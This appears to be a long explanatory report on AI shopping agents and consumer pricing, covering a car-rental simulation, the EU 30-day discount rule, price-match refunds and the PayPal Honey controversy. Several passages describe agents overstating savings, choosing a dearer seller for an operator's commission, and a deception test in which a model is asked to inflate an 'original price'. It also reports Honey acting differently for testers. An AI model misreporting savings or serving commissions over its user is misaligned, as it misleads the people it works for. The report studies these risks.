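Sellers may also change their fees when enough customers have AI assistants that avoid those fees. Huang and Xiao explored this in 30 simulated car-rental markets, where language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day, which was less than their costs, and relied on two fees to make up the difference. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which a renter could avoid only by filling the tank. The other was a preselected add-on of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online.

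Half of the renters received an assistant. Assisted renters saved $13.70 a day when the companies could not change their prices, but only $8.70 when the companies could respond. The companies raised their daily rates by an average of $4.40 and cut their fees, recovering about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 24% to 86%.

Only $5.00 of the remaining saving came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoided taxi fares, because some unassisted renters never finished booking a car and had to pay $120 for taxis. A price check would miss this benefit because it can only examine completed purchases.

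Higher daily rates could have hurt renters without assistants, who might have kept paying the fees as well. A simpler model had predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the simulation, the companies cut their fees for everyone, and these renters' spending rose by only $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94, so there was no clear burden.

Real renters may fare differently from the simulated ones, who read the rental terms on 82.5% of days. Research on real online shoppers found that at most 1% opened the fine print, and customers who don't read the terms give a company less reason to drop a hidden fee. The results also depended on which language model ran the companies. With a different model, the companies charged no fees 87% of the time. In another version, where renters didn't read the terms and companies kept their fees high, the arrival of assistants raised what unassisted renters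 paid by $5.60 a day. The simulation therefore shows one way sellers could respond, but its dollar figures are not forecasts.

If real companies move fees into their daily rates, price histories will be misleading for a while. A renter who used to pay $70 a day plus a $12 daily add-on and now pays $74.40 with no add-on saves $7.60 a day, but a chart of daily rates would show a $4.40 increase.

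## The European 30-day discount rule and claims of savings

After a purchase, an agent may tell its user, "You saved $51." The figure comes from a subtraction:

claimed saving = reference price − paid price

A reference price is the higher "was" or "list" price against which a seller claims a discount. The discount is the reference price minus the sale price, which is the same calculation as a price check with the sign reversed. But the seller often supplies this benchmark and has a reason to set it high.

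Suppose the agent paid $149 for a coffee machine with a list price of $200. The shop has charged $150 for most of the year, and its lowest price in the previous 30 days was $145.

| Reference price | Amount | Claimed saving | Share of reference price |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $200 | $51 | 25.5% |
| Usual price | $150 | $1 | 0.7% |
| Lowest price in 30 days | $145 | −$4 | −2.8% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but none of the figures shows whether the agent chose well. If another shop had the same machine for $140 on the same terms, the user lost $9, and the report could still claim a saving of $51. The reason is clearer with the counterfactual price, here $140, written into the formula:

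claimed saving = (reference price − counterfactual price) − loss

With these numbers, $51 = $60 − $9. A high enough reference price can hide a loss of any size.

### What the European rule requires

Since 28 May 2022, European Union law has required sellers who announce a price reduction to show the prior price. Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, defines this as the lowest price the seller applied during a period of at least 30 days before the reduction. The coffee machine's prior price would be $145, so the shop could not announce $149 as a reduction.

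The supermarket chain Aldi Süd read the rule differently. It advertised bananas at €1.29, about 23% below its last price of €1.69. But it had already charged €1.29 within the previous 30 days, as it disclosed in the advertisement. A German consumer association argued that stating the lowest price was not enough, and a German court referred the question to the EU's highest court.

In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the association (*A price reduction announced in an advertisement must be calculated*, 2024). A seller must calculate the percentage from the 30-day low, which in this case gives a reduction of zero. A promotional phrase such as "price highlight" must also be based on that low. The German court then ruled against Aldi, according to Particle.news' *Aldi Süd Loses Court Battle Over Misleading Discount Practices*.

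The directive lets national governments allow a shorter period for goods on the market for less than 30 days, as RPC's *European Commission publishes guidance on price promotions under the Omnibus Directive* notes. They can also set different rules for goods that spoil quickly and for sales in which the discount grows in steps. Under such rules, a shop that cuts a €100 coat to €80 and then to €60 could keep measuring the discount from €100, because the €80 price was part of the same sale. The directive covers goods, so its 30-day rule does not apply to flights or hotel rooms.

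The rule can also prevent a shop from advertising a genuine discount. At $120, the coffee grinder in the earlier price-tracking example was cheaper than on most of the previous 90 days. But a two-day sale had set its 30-day low at $105, so a European shop could not have advertised $120 as a reduction. The 30-day low makes it harder for sellers to exaggerate discounts, but it is a poor measure of what a product normally costs.

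### Misleading buyers within the rule

A seller can comply with the 30-day limit by keeping the price high for long enough. Suppose a shop usually sells a garden grill for €150, of which €40 is profit. It normally sells ten grills in March and 100 in April. If it charges €200 throughout March and sells none, it loses €400 of profit. On 1 April it cuts the price to €149, which is €1 below the usual price, and truthfully advertises a 25% discount from €200, its lowest price in the previous 30 days. If the advertisement attracts 15 extra buyers, the April profit rises from €4,000 to €4,485, which more than covers the loss in March.

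The EU's general law on unfair commercial practices might still forbid this, but a regulator would have to look at more than 30 days of prices. The trick costs a shop least with seasonal goods, because the shop can charge the high price when few people are buying.

A long sale can also mislead, because the 30 days are counted back from the start of the reduction and the definition doesn't limit how long the sale can last. A machine cut from €200 to €149 in January might therefore still carry a €200 reference price in June, when €149 has become its normal price.

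Sellers may also avoid percentages and write only "sale" or "bargain price". According to Conventus Law, German lawmakers said such general statements fall outside their national version of the rule. The European Commission, however, says a general claim can fall under the rule if it creates the impression of a reduction. The Aldi judgment seems to support the Commission's view, since the court applied the rule to a phrase with no number in it.

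In a position paper, EuroCommerce (2024), which represents European retailers, asked for the prior price to be the lowest one charged "to all customers", which would exclude private discounts. Under that definition, a shop could charge its loyalty members €129 and everyone else €169 for a month, then offer everyone €149 and advertise it as €20 off. The claim would be fair to most shoppers, but an agent that repeated it to a loyalty member would be reporting a saving when that member's price had risen by €20.

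### Recommended prices and the retailers' defence

Many discount claims use the manufacturer's recommended price instead of the shop's own earlier price. Aldi Süd advertised an energy drink at €0.99, marked "–23%", beside a crossed-out recommended price of €1.29. A higher court in Düsseldorf found this misleading because the percentage was not based on the 30-day low, according to Particle.news' *Court Bars Aldi Süd’s UVP Percent-Off Ads Citing 30-Day Price Rule*. The court allowed a further appeal.

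EuroCommerce wants the law to distinguish price reductions, where a shop lowers its own price, from comparisons with some other figure. It proposes keeping the 30-day rule for reductions and expressly allowing comparisons, with clear criteria for when a reference price is fair.

The best argument for list prices is that they show shoppers where a product stands in the market. Someone who knows little about coffee machines may learn from a $200 list price that the manufacturer considers the machine comparable to others at $200, not to those at $150. A 30-day low can't provide that information. A shop that always sells below the list price may also want to say so, even though it has not reduced its own price.

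This argument is reasonable when the manufacturer sets the list price honestly and some shops charge it. If no one charges $200, the list price may be only what the manufacturer wants buyers to think the machine is worth. Even when the list price is honest, a buyer has not saved $51 if they could have bought the machine for $150 on almost any day of the year.

National rules on price comparisons differ. French guidance lets a seller announce a reduction or make a comparison, but apparently not both together. EuroCommerce (2022) says this contradicts the Commission's guidance. The Dutch regulator, ACM, requires sellers who use a term such as "recommended retail price" to explain it in text always shown right beside the price. An agent that copies the price into its report will probably omit the explanation.

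### American guidance on former prices

In the United States, the FTC's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing, which date from 1967, set no fixed number of days. They treat a former price as genuine if the seller openly offered the item at that price, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period in the recent past, even if none sold. In one example, a shop that normally charges $7.50 for a pen raises the price to $10 for a few days, then advertises $7.50 as a bargain. Under the guides this is a false claim, and the European rule would also catch it, because the 30-day low would be $7.50.

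Under the guides, the test for a list price is whether shops in the area make substantial sales at that price. A $200 list price would be risky if nearly every shop charged $150.

The flexible American standard may suit unusual cases better than a fixed 30-day period, but it is harder for a user or an agent to apply. Someone with a complete price history can find a 30-day low in seconds, whereas deciding whether three weeks at $200 was "reasonably substantial" requires judgement about the product and the seller's intentions.

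The guides are not binding, so to act against a seller, the FTC has to show that a particular claim was deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission Act. State officials and buyers can also sue under state consumer laws.

### Price increases presented as discounts on Amazon

Both approaches mainly address whether the reference price is genuine. In *Framing Price Increase as Discount*, Park, Xie and Xie (2022) identified an Amazon pricing practice that depends on when the list price appears. A seller raises a product's price and adds a list price at the same time. A few days later, the price falls and the list price disappears.

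The researchers found this pattern most often among vacuum cleaners, where buyers paid 23% more on average than they would have a day earlier (University of Florida, 2022). It was less common among digital cameras, blenders, drones and books.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner costs $100 on Monday. On Tuesday the price rises to $123, and a list price of $150 appears beside it. An agent that buys on Tuesday could report a saving of $27, although the user has paid $23 more than Monday's price. A price history would reveal the increase, but checking whether the $150 was inflated might not reveal a problem, because it could be a real recommended price.

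The false discounts increased sales despite the higher prices and improved the products' positions in Amazon's sales rankings. This is good evidence that discount claims influence buyers, because a price increase alone would normally reduce sales. However, sellers chose when to raise their prices, so part of the increase could reflect demand they had anticipated. The higher ranking can also outlast the offer, so a later shopper, or an agent that treats popularity as a sign of quality, may favor the vacuum cleaner partly because of the earlier false discount.

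Under the European rule, the Tuesday seller would have to measure any announced reduction from Monday's $100 or a lower price, so it would have no discount to announce. But if the law treated the reference to $150 as a price comparison rather than a reduction, the seller might be able to keep the claim. The dispute over recommended prices therefore affects how well the rule works against this practice.

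Not every industry inflates its reference prices. The regulator found that the non-member price at the British supermarkets discussed earlier was usually genuine. Because some discount claims are accurate and others are not, an agent has to check the price history of the particular product.

### When an agent reports the saving

The simplest way for an agent to calculate a saving is to subtract the price it paid from the list price on the product page. If the seller's claim about the list price is false, the agent repeats it in a message to a user who expects the agent to act in their interest. The message arrives after the purchase, so it mainly affects whether the user keeps the product and trusts the agent with the next purchase.

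An operator can benefit from reporting large savings even if it earns no commission. Suppose it charges $120 a year for an agent that makes 12 purchases like the coffee machine. The agent saved its user $612 compared with the list prices, about five times the fee, but only $12 compared with the usual prices. The coupon extension Honey similarly made savings a selling point by promising to find the best coupon.

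Charging a share of the savings would create a stronger incentive to overstate them. A 20% fee on the claimed $51 would be $10.20, so a user who had saved $1 compared with the usual price would be $9.20 worse off.

Reported savings can also distort the agent's choices. Suppose one coffee machine costs $149 and has a list price of $200, while an equally good one costs $140 and has a list price of $145. The reported saving is $51 on the first and $5 on the second. An operator that judged its agent by reported savings would reward it for spending $9 more.

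The European 30-day rule may not cover these reports directly. It deals with prices a trader has applied, and an operator that only arranges purchases from other shops has no earlier price of its own. General laws against misleading commercial claims would be more relevant.

Sellers can use software to write these claims too. *DECOR*, a 2026 test of deception by language models, includes a scenario in which a marketing manager wants help selling headphones when similar products cost about $80. The test asks the model how high to set the "original price" so that the discount looks significant, and the manager offers the model a share of the resulting bonus.

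An agent can also make mistakes with genuine figures. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 291 simulated shopping tasks involving several products and a choice of coupons, and checked whether each final message gave complete and correct prices, subtotals, discounts and totals. The pass rate ranged from 45.0% to 94.8% across 22 combinations of model and setting. GPT-5.5 passed 90.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 70.8% when it didn't. A missing figure counted as a failure, so these rates don't show how often an agent stated a false number. The test also didn't check whether the original prices were genuine.

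### Tests of agents and discount claims

Direct tests of whether shopping agents accept false discounts are hard to find, though several studies come close. The closest is the CAVEAT simulated shop by Li and colleagues, described in the section on late fees. Without sales tactics, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in all 60 trials. When the shop gave other products discount badges, reference prices and descriptions that highlighted certain features, that number fell to 56.

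Four failures are weak evidence of an effect. If the tactics had made no difference, all four would still have fallen in the same condition by chance about 12% of the time. The test also combined reference prices with other promotional features, so it can't show which mattered. The reference prices were real, because the researchers excluded invented former prices.

In 23 trials from the same study, an agent found the best product but then rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging an important fact. The most common mistake was confusing the "list price" with the price the user would pay. In this study, "list price" may mean the price listed in the search results, so the mistake is not clear evidence that agents misunderstand crossed-out prices.

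*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added phrases such as "Flash Sale ends soon" to products and found a clear split between models in how they responded. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the total at checkout to 120% of the correct amount. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, consistently failed to detect the change, even when instructed to check that the total matched the items, shipping and taxes. A false former price could be harder to catch, because every number on the page can add up correctly and the agent would need evidence from another day.

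*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes a method that could measure the effect of a false discount in money. The researchers showed language models two closely matched products, added a sales phrase to one, then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. When the prices were equal, the models chose the product with the sales phrase at least 95% of the time for each of six versions of the phrases, so the six looked equally powerful. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to about $32 on a $150 product.

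None of the study's main phrases mentioned a former price. A researcher could add "Was $200" to the listing for one of two identical $150 machines and measure how much extra an agent would pay for it. In a second version, the agent could look up a price history showing that the shop had never charged $200. If the agent still paid extra, the researcher could see whether it had ignored the history or never looked it up.

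### A more useful savings report

An agent that can see a price history, as Amazon's assistant can, doesn't need to rely on the seller's reference price. For the coffee machine, a useful report would include the $149 the user paid, the $150 the shop usually charges and the $145 it charged within the past 30 days. The report could mention the $200 list price separately, without calling the difference a saving.

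The report should also give the next-best offer the agent found at the time. If that was $152 for the same machine on the same terms, the agent could fairly say it had saved $3 compared with that offer. That figure is closer to what the user wants to know, but the agent could still inflate it by searching only expensive shops, so the report would need to list the shops the agent searched.

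## Price-match guarantees and refunds after purchase

A user who finds a lower price after a purchase can sometimes get the difference back. Suppose an agent pays $120 for a coffee grinder and the same shop cuts the price to $105 four days later. Many American retailers will refund the $15 to a customer who asks, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

There are five main remedies, and they differ in who pays. A shop that matches prices lowers its own price to a rival's and gives up the difference. A shop that offers price adjustments refunds the difference if it later cuts its own price. Under card price protection, a benefit of some credit cards, the card issuer pays if an item bought with the card turns up for less. Under a travel site's fare guarantee, the site pays if the same trip becomes cheaper on another site soon after booking or, under some guarantees, if the price drops later.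 A traveler with a refundable booking can cancel it and book again at a lower price, and the hotel or airline loses the difference.

Price matching and price adjustments deal with different causes of a price gap. If a shop would have matched a rival's $105 at the time of purchase, an agent that paid $120 there without asking for the match cost its user $15. A price adjustment covers a later cut by the same shop, which the agent usually couldn't have foreseen. Shops are often more willing to refund their own later cuts than to refund the difference from a rival's price, so a user may find it easier to recover money when the agent made no mistake than when it missed a lower price.

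### Terms at two retailers and a card issuer

Best Buy's *Price Match Guarantee*, in terms dated 16 January 2026, matches certain rivals' prices at the time of sale and refunds the difference if Best Buy lowers its own price before the return period ends. Target stopped matching rivals' prices on 28 July 2025, saying its customers "overwhelmingly price match Target and not other retailers", according to Axios' *Target drops competitor price matching starting Monday* (2025).

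Capital One's *Your Guide to Card Benefits* (2026) describes price protection on several of the bank's credit cards. The benefit pays when another store advertises the identical item for less, but only for the part of the difference that the original store's policy doesn't cover.

| | Best Buy | Target | Capital One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lower price counts after purchase | Its own | Its own | Another store's |
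| Usual time limit | 15 days, or 60 for paying members | 14 days | 120 days |
| Proof of the lower price | Current price | Current price, no screenshots | Complete, dated advertisement |
| Stated maximum refund | None | None | $250 per item, $1,000 a year |

Both retailers allow more time during the holidays. According to Money Talks News' *Price Dropped? 3 Big Stores Will Refund the Difference* (2026), Best Buy will honor requests until 15 January 2027 on most products bought from 30 October to 31 December. Target covers purchases made on or after 1 November if its price drops on or before 24 December.

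Target doesn't accept screenshots, so a saved copy of a page can help a user judge an agent but won't get the user a refund. The lower price must still be available when the customer asks, so a two-hour overnight price cut may appear in a price tracker's chart but be useless for a claim. Capital One accepts a printed web page, but it must show the model number, the date of publication and the shop's customer service number.

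Consumers' Checkbook, a nonprofit consumer group, checked the policies of about 100 large retailers in January 2024. Most price-adjustment periods lasted between 7 and 30 days. Amazon and Walmart offered neither price matching nor adjustments. Customers of such retailers can return an item and buy it again at the lower price, which may be worth the trouble for a coffee grinder but probably not for a refrigerator.

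### Cancelling and rebooking

Cancelling a refundable booking works the same way and is usually easier, since the traveler has nothing to send back. It also avoids arguments over whether a lower price qualifies. A fare guarantee has to define what counts as the same trip, and a travel site can reasonably refuse to compare a basic ticket with one that allows changes. A traveler who cancels and rebooks can accept any offer, including a member rate or a personal discount.

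The chance to rebook makes a flexible rate more valuable. In the earlier hotel example, a room cost $170 with no refund or $200 with free cancellation, and the flexible rate was cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling was above 15%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the flexible rate will fall by $40 before the deadline, and that the agent will rebook if it does. A guest who goes on the trip then pays an average of

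$200 − 0.30 × $40 = $188

and the flexible rate is cheaper if the chance of cancelling is above about 10%. The agent should secure the new room before cancelling the old one, in case the hotel sells out between the two steps.

### Offers that guarantees exclude

Guarantees tend to exclude the offers that are hardest to compare. Target will match a deal that members of its loyalty program get automatically, but won't apply a "just-for-you" bonus to a price match. Best Buy excludes prices available only to certain groups, such as members. If a neighbor gets a personal discount that lowers the grinder to $105, the user can't claim the $15 difference.

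Random price tests could also prevent a price match, because Target may decline a request if its staff can't verify the lower price. In a test like Instacart's, the employee checking could be in a different price group from the customer and see $120 instead of the lower price.

Best Buy doesn't match third-party sellers on its own site or on rivals' sites, so a low price on Amazon may not count even when Amazon is one of the rivals it matches. Best Buy also excludes bundles and requires the same brand, model number and color. A grinder whose model number differs only because the box includes a cleaning brush would not qualify. According to Consumers' Checkbook, many retailers avoid matching prices by selling exclusive products.

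Best Buy doesn't match rivals' prices between the Thursday before Thanksgiving and the Monday after it, which this year meant 19 to 30 November. An agent that bought the grinder there on 20 November could not have claimed a rival's Black Friday price. With so many exclusions, a refused claim is weak evidence of whether the agent overpaid.

### What a claim is worth

The average value of trying to claim on a purchase is

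value = chance of a price drop × average drop × chance the claim succeeds − effort

If the grinder has a 30% chance of becoming cheaper within the time limit, the average drop is $15, and 80% of claims succeed, the expected refund is 0.30 × $15 × 0.80 = $3.60.

Someone doing this by hand has to watch the price after every purchase but files a claim only if it falls. If watching takes 10 minutes and claiming takes 15, the average effort per purchase is 10 + 0.30 × 15 = 14.5 minutes. For a user who values their time at $20 an hour, that costs $4.83, so they lose $1.23 on average. If an agent could do the same work for 20 cents, the user would gain $3.40 on average. Over 50 such purchases, the user would lose about $62 by hand or gain $170 with the agent.

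Card claims take more work. Filing one by hand typically takes about 45 minutes, according to Startup Guide's *Earny* (2024). That time is worth $15 to this user, so a guaranteed $15 refund would only break even.

A refund policy can also affect where an agent should buy. If Amazon sells the grinder for $118 without price adjustments and Best Buy sells it for $120 with them, Best Buy is the better choice when the expected gain is $3.40. A price check would wrongly count the extra $2 as a mistake. But the agent has to check the price again after the purchase, or the user gets no benefit from paying the extra $2.

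Some companies are already promoting this use of agents. PayPal's *What is agentic commerce?* lists monitoring price drops for potential refunds among a shopping agent's tasks after a purchase. Alder's *Stores owe you money. Go get it* advertises a free tool that connects to ChatGPT or Claude and picks a store that will refund the difference if the price later drops. For now, the user has to paste the refund request into the store's chat.

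### Paribus, Earny and automatic claims

Automatic refund claims are at least a decade old. In 2016, the refund services Paribus and Earny each took 25% of the refunds they won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As apps make it easier to seek refunds, Amazon limits its reimbursement* (2016). Earny scanned users' email for receipts, searched for lower prices and filed the claims.

Two days after Earny's launch, Amazon began rejecting its claims. Amazon said it matched prices only on televisions and earlier payouts had been exceptions, and denied changing its policy. Engadget's *Amazon no longer offers refunds for after-the-sale price drops* (2016) suggested Amazon might be reacting to automatic claim services. About 30% of Earny's business came from Amazon purchases.

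Card issuers then cut back price protection. The Points Guy's *Explosion in Claims Force Changes to Credit Card Price Protection Policies* (2018) reports that Citi paid more than 575,000 refunds in 2017, worth $18.7 million, or about $33 each. In July 2018, Citi lowered its maximum refund from $500 to $200 per claim and from $2,500 to $1,000 a year. Chase removed price protection from several cards. Both banks declined to blame the apps, but an employee of a major card issuer called the growth in claims "explosive".

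Discover kept its price protection at first, but customers had to phone before making a claim, which made claims harder to automate. Upgraded Points now lists Discover and Citi among the issuers that have dropped the benefit completely.

The services didn't last either. Paribus became a free Capital One service, according to Millennial Money's *Capital One Price Protection Review*. Capital One ended it in January 2023, according to FinanceBuzz's *Capital One Shopping Price Protection Review*. Earny moved to a subscription of $19.99 a year, according to Money Done Right's *Earny Review*, which was cheaper than a 25% fee on refunds for anyone who received more than about $80 a year. In a complaint on the Better Business Bureau's website, one subscriber said Earny had stopped replying in 2023 and its login page had not worked for almost a year.

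Walmart's refund service, Savings Catcher, compared customers' purchases with rivals' advertised prices and paid the difference in gift cards. Walmart closed the service in 2019, according to Modern Retail (2025).

A shop can afford a generous guarantee when few people use it. Suppose 100 customers are each entitled to $15. The shop pays $75 if five of them claim, but $1,200 if software claims for 80 of them. None of these companies said that automatic claims had made it change its terms, but the timing makes that a likely cause for Amazon and the card issuers. A phone call or a form is also less of an obstacle to a 2026 agent than it was to Earny. Today's refund policies may not survive if many agents start to claim.

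### Whether guarantees keep prices high

Economists disagree about whether price matching helps buyers. Steven Salop argued in 1986 that a guarantee can deter rivals from cutting their prices. Suppose two shops each buy the grinder for $90 and sell it for $120. With 50 customers, each shop makes a profit of $1,500. If one shop cuts its price to $110 and attracts 30 of the other's customers, its profit rises to 80 × $20 = $1,600. But if the other shop promises to match any price, its customers can stay and still pay $110. The first shop then earns only 50 × $20 = $1,000, so it leaves its price at $120.

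Edlin (1997) adds in *Do Guaranteed-Low-Price Policies Guarantee High Prices* that guarantees let shops charge informed and uninformed customers different amounts. A shop can charge everyone $130 and refund $20 only to those who point out a rival's price of $110.

The opposing view is that a guarantee signals low prices. A cheap shop can make the promise at little cost because few customers will find a better offer, while an expensive shop would face many claims. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* points out that people in retail often see a new guarantee as the start of a price war. Stores that introduce one often cut their prices too and typically lose profits, which is hard to explain if the purpose is to keep prices high.

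Evidence for Salop's view comes from German gas stations. Shell introduced a guarantee for its cardholders in May 2015, and within weeks there were attempts at tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Cabral, Dürr and colleagues (2021), in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, argue that the two events were connected. They tested this using differences in where Shell had stations and in who lived nearby, and found effects large enough to matter economically.

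Research on US online electronics prices gives some support to both sides. *Price Matching and Platform Pricing* (Bottasso, Marocco and Robbiano, 2021) found that prices fell after a matching policy ended. The policy had kept prices high for products that ranked well in online searches, but prices of less visible products had fallen while it was in force.

The two views are compatible, because a shop can be cheaper than its rivals while its guarantee discourages them from undercutting it. For popular electronics, the evidence favors Salop's view. A price check can't detect this kind of harm. If guarantees keep every shop's price at $120, the check will find no gap and correctly clear the agent, since no shop offered a lower price.

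Purchasing agents could strengthen or weaken the deterrent effect of price-match guarantees on price cuts. When claiming is a nuisance, some customers go to the cheaper shop instead, so a price cut still wins business. Agents that claim automatically would keep more of those customers with the original shop. But agents also make it easier to switch shops, which would make a price cut more rewarding.

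### Refunds and the agent's choice

Suppose two agents each buy the grinder for $120, and each gets a $15 refund when the shop cuts its price to $105 a week later. The first agent had found no lower price, but the second had passed over an otherwise identical $100 offer because the $120 shop paid the agent's operator a commission. Both users end up paying $105 and may be equally pleased, although the second could have paid $5 less. The refund returns most of what the second user overpaid, but it doesn't reveal that the agent chose disloyally.

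Charging a share of refunds, as Paribus and Earny did, would create a further conflict of interest for an agent that also chose where to buy. At 25%, its operator would earn $3.75 from the $15 refund but nothing if the agent had initially found the grinder for $100. The agent's report should therefore list the refund separately from the original price, because a user who saw only the final $105 would have no reason to ask why the agent had paid $120.

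## PayPal Honey and the savings tool paid by commission

If an agent passed over a cheaper grinder to earn a commission, its user would probably never find out. Users of PayPal Honey, a free browser extension that promises to find the best coupon, may have had a similar problem for years, because the stores where they shop pay for the service.

Ryan Hudson and George Ruan founded Honey in 2012, and PayPal bought it in 2020 for about $4 billion. When a user reaches checkout at a partner store, Honey offers to look for coupon codes. If the user accepts, it tries the codes it has on file and applies the one that saves the most. The store pays Honey a commission on the sale, and Honey passes part of it to the user as cash back.

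In December 2024, MegaLag, a YouTube investigator from New Zealand, accused Honey of taking commissions that belonged to the creators who had recommended the products, and of letting partner stores withhold better coupons from its users (Smith, 2024, *Honey, the popular browser extension promoted by MrBeast and over a thousand*). Of the two practices, only withholding coupons makes shoppers pay more.

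### Last-click attribution and the hidden tab

Most stores that pay commissions use last-click attribution, which gives the whole commission to whoever's link the buyer followed last before the purchase. Each creator's link contains an ID, which the store copies into a cookie in the buyer's browser. The cookie lasts 24 hours to 90 days. If the buyer follows another creator's link to the same store in that time, the new ID replaces the old one, and the earlier creator gets nothing.

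The system is simple, and the store pays only one commission per sale. But the commission goes to whoever comes last, even if someone else did more to persuade the buyer, and a coupon tool that appears at checkout is well placed to come last.

A group of creators is suing PayPal, and their *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026) traces one purchase. Justin Tech Tips, a YouTube channel that reviews gaming hardware, links to a computer case sold by the retailer Adorama. When a viewer clicks the link, Adorama stores the channel's ID, 915793, in the viewer's browser. At checkout, Honey offers to activate cash back. If the viewer accepts, Honey briefly opens an extra tab and loads Adorama's site through a link containing PayPal's ID. Adorama treats this as a new referral, replaces 915793 with PayPal's ID and pays PayPal the commission. The viewer pays the same price either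 way, so the receipt would not show the switch.

The creators allege that until December 2024 Honey replaced their IDs even when it had found no coupon and the user had only closed its window. By March 2025, tests showed that it had stopped doing so in that situation. In May, Honey sometimes told users who had followed a creator's link that Honey was disabled on the site, and invited them to reactivate it to earn rewards. It did not tell users who reactivated it that the creator would lose the commission.

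In December 2025, an expert working for the creators bought a Dell cable through Justin Tech Tips' link without using Honey, and the channel earned $2.45. The expert then repeated the purchase with Honey, which replaced the channel's ID, and the channel earned nothing. This is good evidence that the switch happens, because the two purchases differed only in the use of Honey. The test doesn't show how often it happens, or how many buyers would have left without buying if Honey hadn't offered a discount.

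PayPal says Honey "follows industry rules and practices, including last-click attribution". That defense is reasonable when a coupon persuades someone to complete a purchase, since Honey then helped the store make the sale, but it is much weaker when Honey found nothing. Some stores also reject the argument in their contracts. The outdoor retailer Backcountry, for example, tells creators that a customer's use of a coupon doesn't by itself count as the last click.

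### Different behavior for testers

Affiliate networks, which connect stores with the people who advertise for them, have "stand-down" rules that forbid browser extensions from interfering when another advertiser's ID is already in the browser. The creators allege that Honey obeyed these rules when it suspected the user was a tester and ignored them for ordinary shoppers.

According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the signals included the age of the user's account, the user's cash-back points and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's own website. Under one version of the rules, Honey would ignore a stand-down rule only if the account had at least 65,000 points. A tester's new account would have had few points or none, so Honey would have followed the stand-down rule throughout the test.

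PayPal said in January 2026 that the code predated its purchase of Honey, seemed to have affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic and was no longer active. It also said it had discovered the code only recently. MegaLag disputes this. MegaLag had described the mechanism to PayPal on 18 December 2025 and received a cease-and-desist letter in reply. PayPal turned the code off on 13 January. MegaLag also argues that the 0.1% figure means little without a date, because PayPal stored the rules on its servers and could change how many users they affected without updating the extension.

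Two networks, Awin and Impact.com, ran their own investigations. Awin's chief executive said its inquiry had "confirmed breaches of our publisher policies", and Impact.com found that Honey had not complied with its rules. Both companies earn money from the sales they track, so they had little commercial reason to invent violations by a large partner. Their findings support the claim that Honey broke stand-down rules, but they don't establish who at Honey or PayPal knew that Honey was treating testers differently.

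### Coupons that stores could withhold

The accusation about coupons matters more for a price check. FindLaw's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, an August 2025 court ruling, quotes Honey advertisements such as "If there's a better price, we'll find it." Honey also advertised average savings of $126 a year. The British shoppers who brought that case alleged that partner stores could choose which coupons Honey showed, and that some withheld their best ones. They also alleged that Honey got its codes from affiliate networks, a website and its own users rather than by searching the internet, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Honey, Where's the Harm* (2026).

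The best evidence comes from Honey's own help page for stores. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that the shoppers took the page to mean that partner stores enter codes that "need not be the lowest prices available". If they read it correctly, Honey was telling stores they could do this, and it had no obvious reason to make that up. But the page doesn't show how often stores did it. The shoppers alleged only that each of them had missed the best code "on at least some occasions", and no court has yet tested that claim against evidence.

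PayPal's statement to Smith did not address whether stores could withhold coupons. It said Honey gives millions of shoppers extra savings "whenever possible" and helps stores by reducing "cart abandonment and comparison shopping". Stores might well pay for that, but users who do less comparison shopping are less likely to find out that another store is cheaper. PayPal has also said it disagrees with the claims in the creators' lawsuits, according to Net Influencer.

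Stores can have a good reason to remove a code. Honey collected codes that its users typed at checkout, and MegaLag found that these included discounts meant for employees, their friends and families, or veterans. Ordinary buyers aren't entitled to use a leaked staff code, so it doesn't belong in the counterfactual price. But users do lose out when a store removes a code that anyone could have used.

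Suppose a store sells a coffee grinder for $120 and publishes a 20% code in its newsletter, but lets Honey use only a 5% code. The user pays $114, and Honey reports a saving of $6. The newsletter code would have brought the price down to $96, so the user overpaid by $18. If Honey earns 5% of what the user pays, it gets $5.70 instead of $4.80. The extra 90 cents is a weak incentive to hide the better code. Honey has a stronger incentive to keep the store as a partner, since a store that objects to its discounts could end the partnership and pay it nothing.

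### Why a user can't check "we found no better code"

If Honey reports that it found no coupon, the receipt shows $120 and no discount. The receipt records the sale but not the search, so it would look the same whether no code existed, Honey didn't have the newsletter code, or the store had told Honey to leave it out.

If a user searches by hand and finds a better code, Honey missed it, as long as the code was valid at the time of purchase and open to that user. Finding no better code proves little, because the user may also have searched in the wrong places. Watching Honey try a long list of codes isn't much reassurance either. According to MegaLag's August 2026 video, as summarized by PPC Land, Honey's database held roughly 50,000 codes, including at least 10,000 expired ones that Honey still tried at checkout.

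A researcher could measure the share of stores where Honey misses a better public code by collecting codes from several hundred stores' newsletters and advertisements, then running Honey at each store in the same minute. To tell poor searching from deliberate withholding, the researcher could run the test before and after stores became partners. If Honey missed more codes after the stores joined, and other coupon tools did not, withholding would be the most likely explanation. The researcher should use ordinary shoppers' accounts, in case Honey treats new accounts differently.

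### The creators' lawsuit

Creators sued PayPal on 29 December 2024, a week after MegaLag's first video. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed their complaint on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) quotes her reason, that the complaint "does not establish the Plaintiffs were in fact entitled to those commissions". The creators had relied on industry custom without quoting any of their contracts with stores. The judge allowed them to refile.

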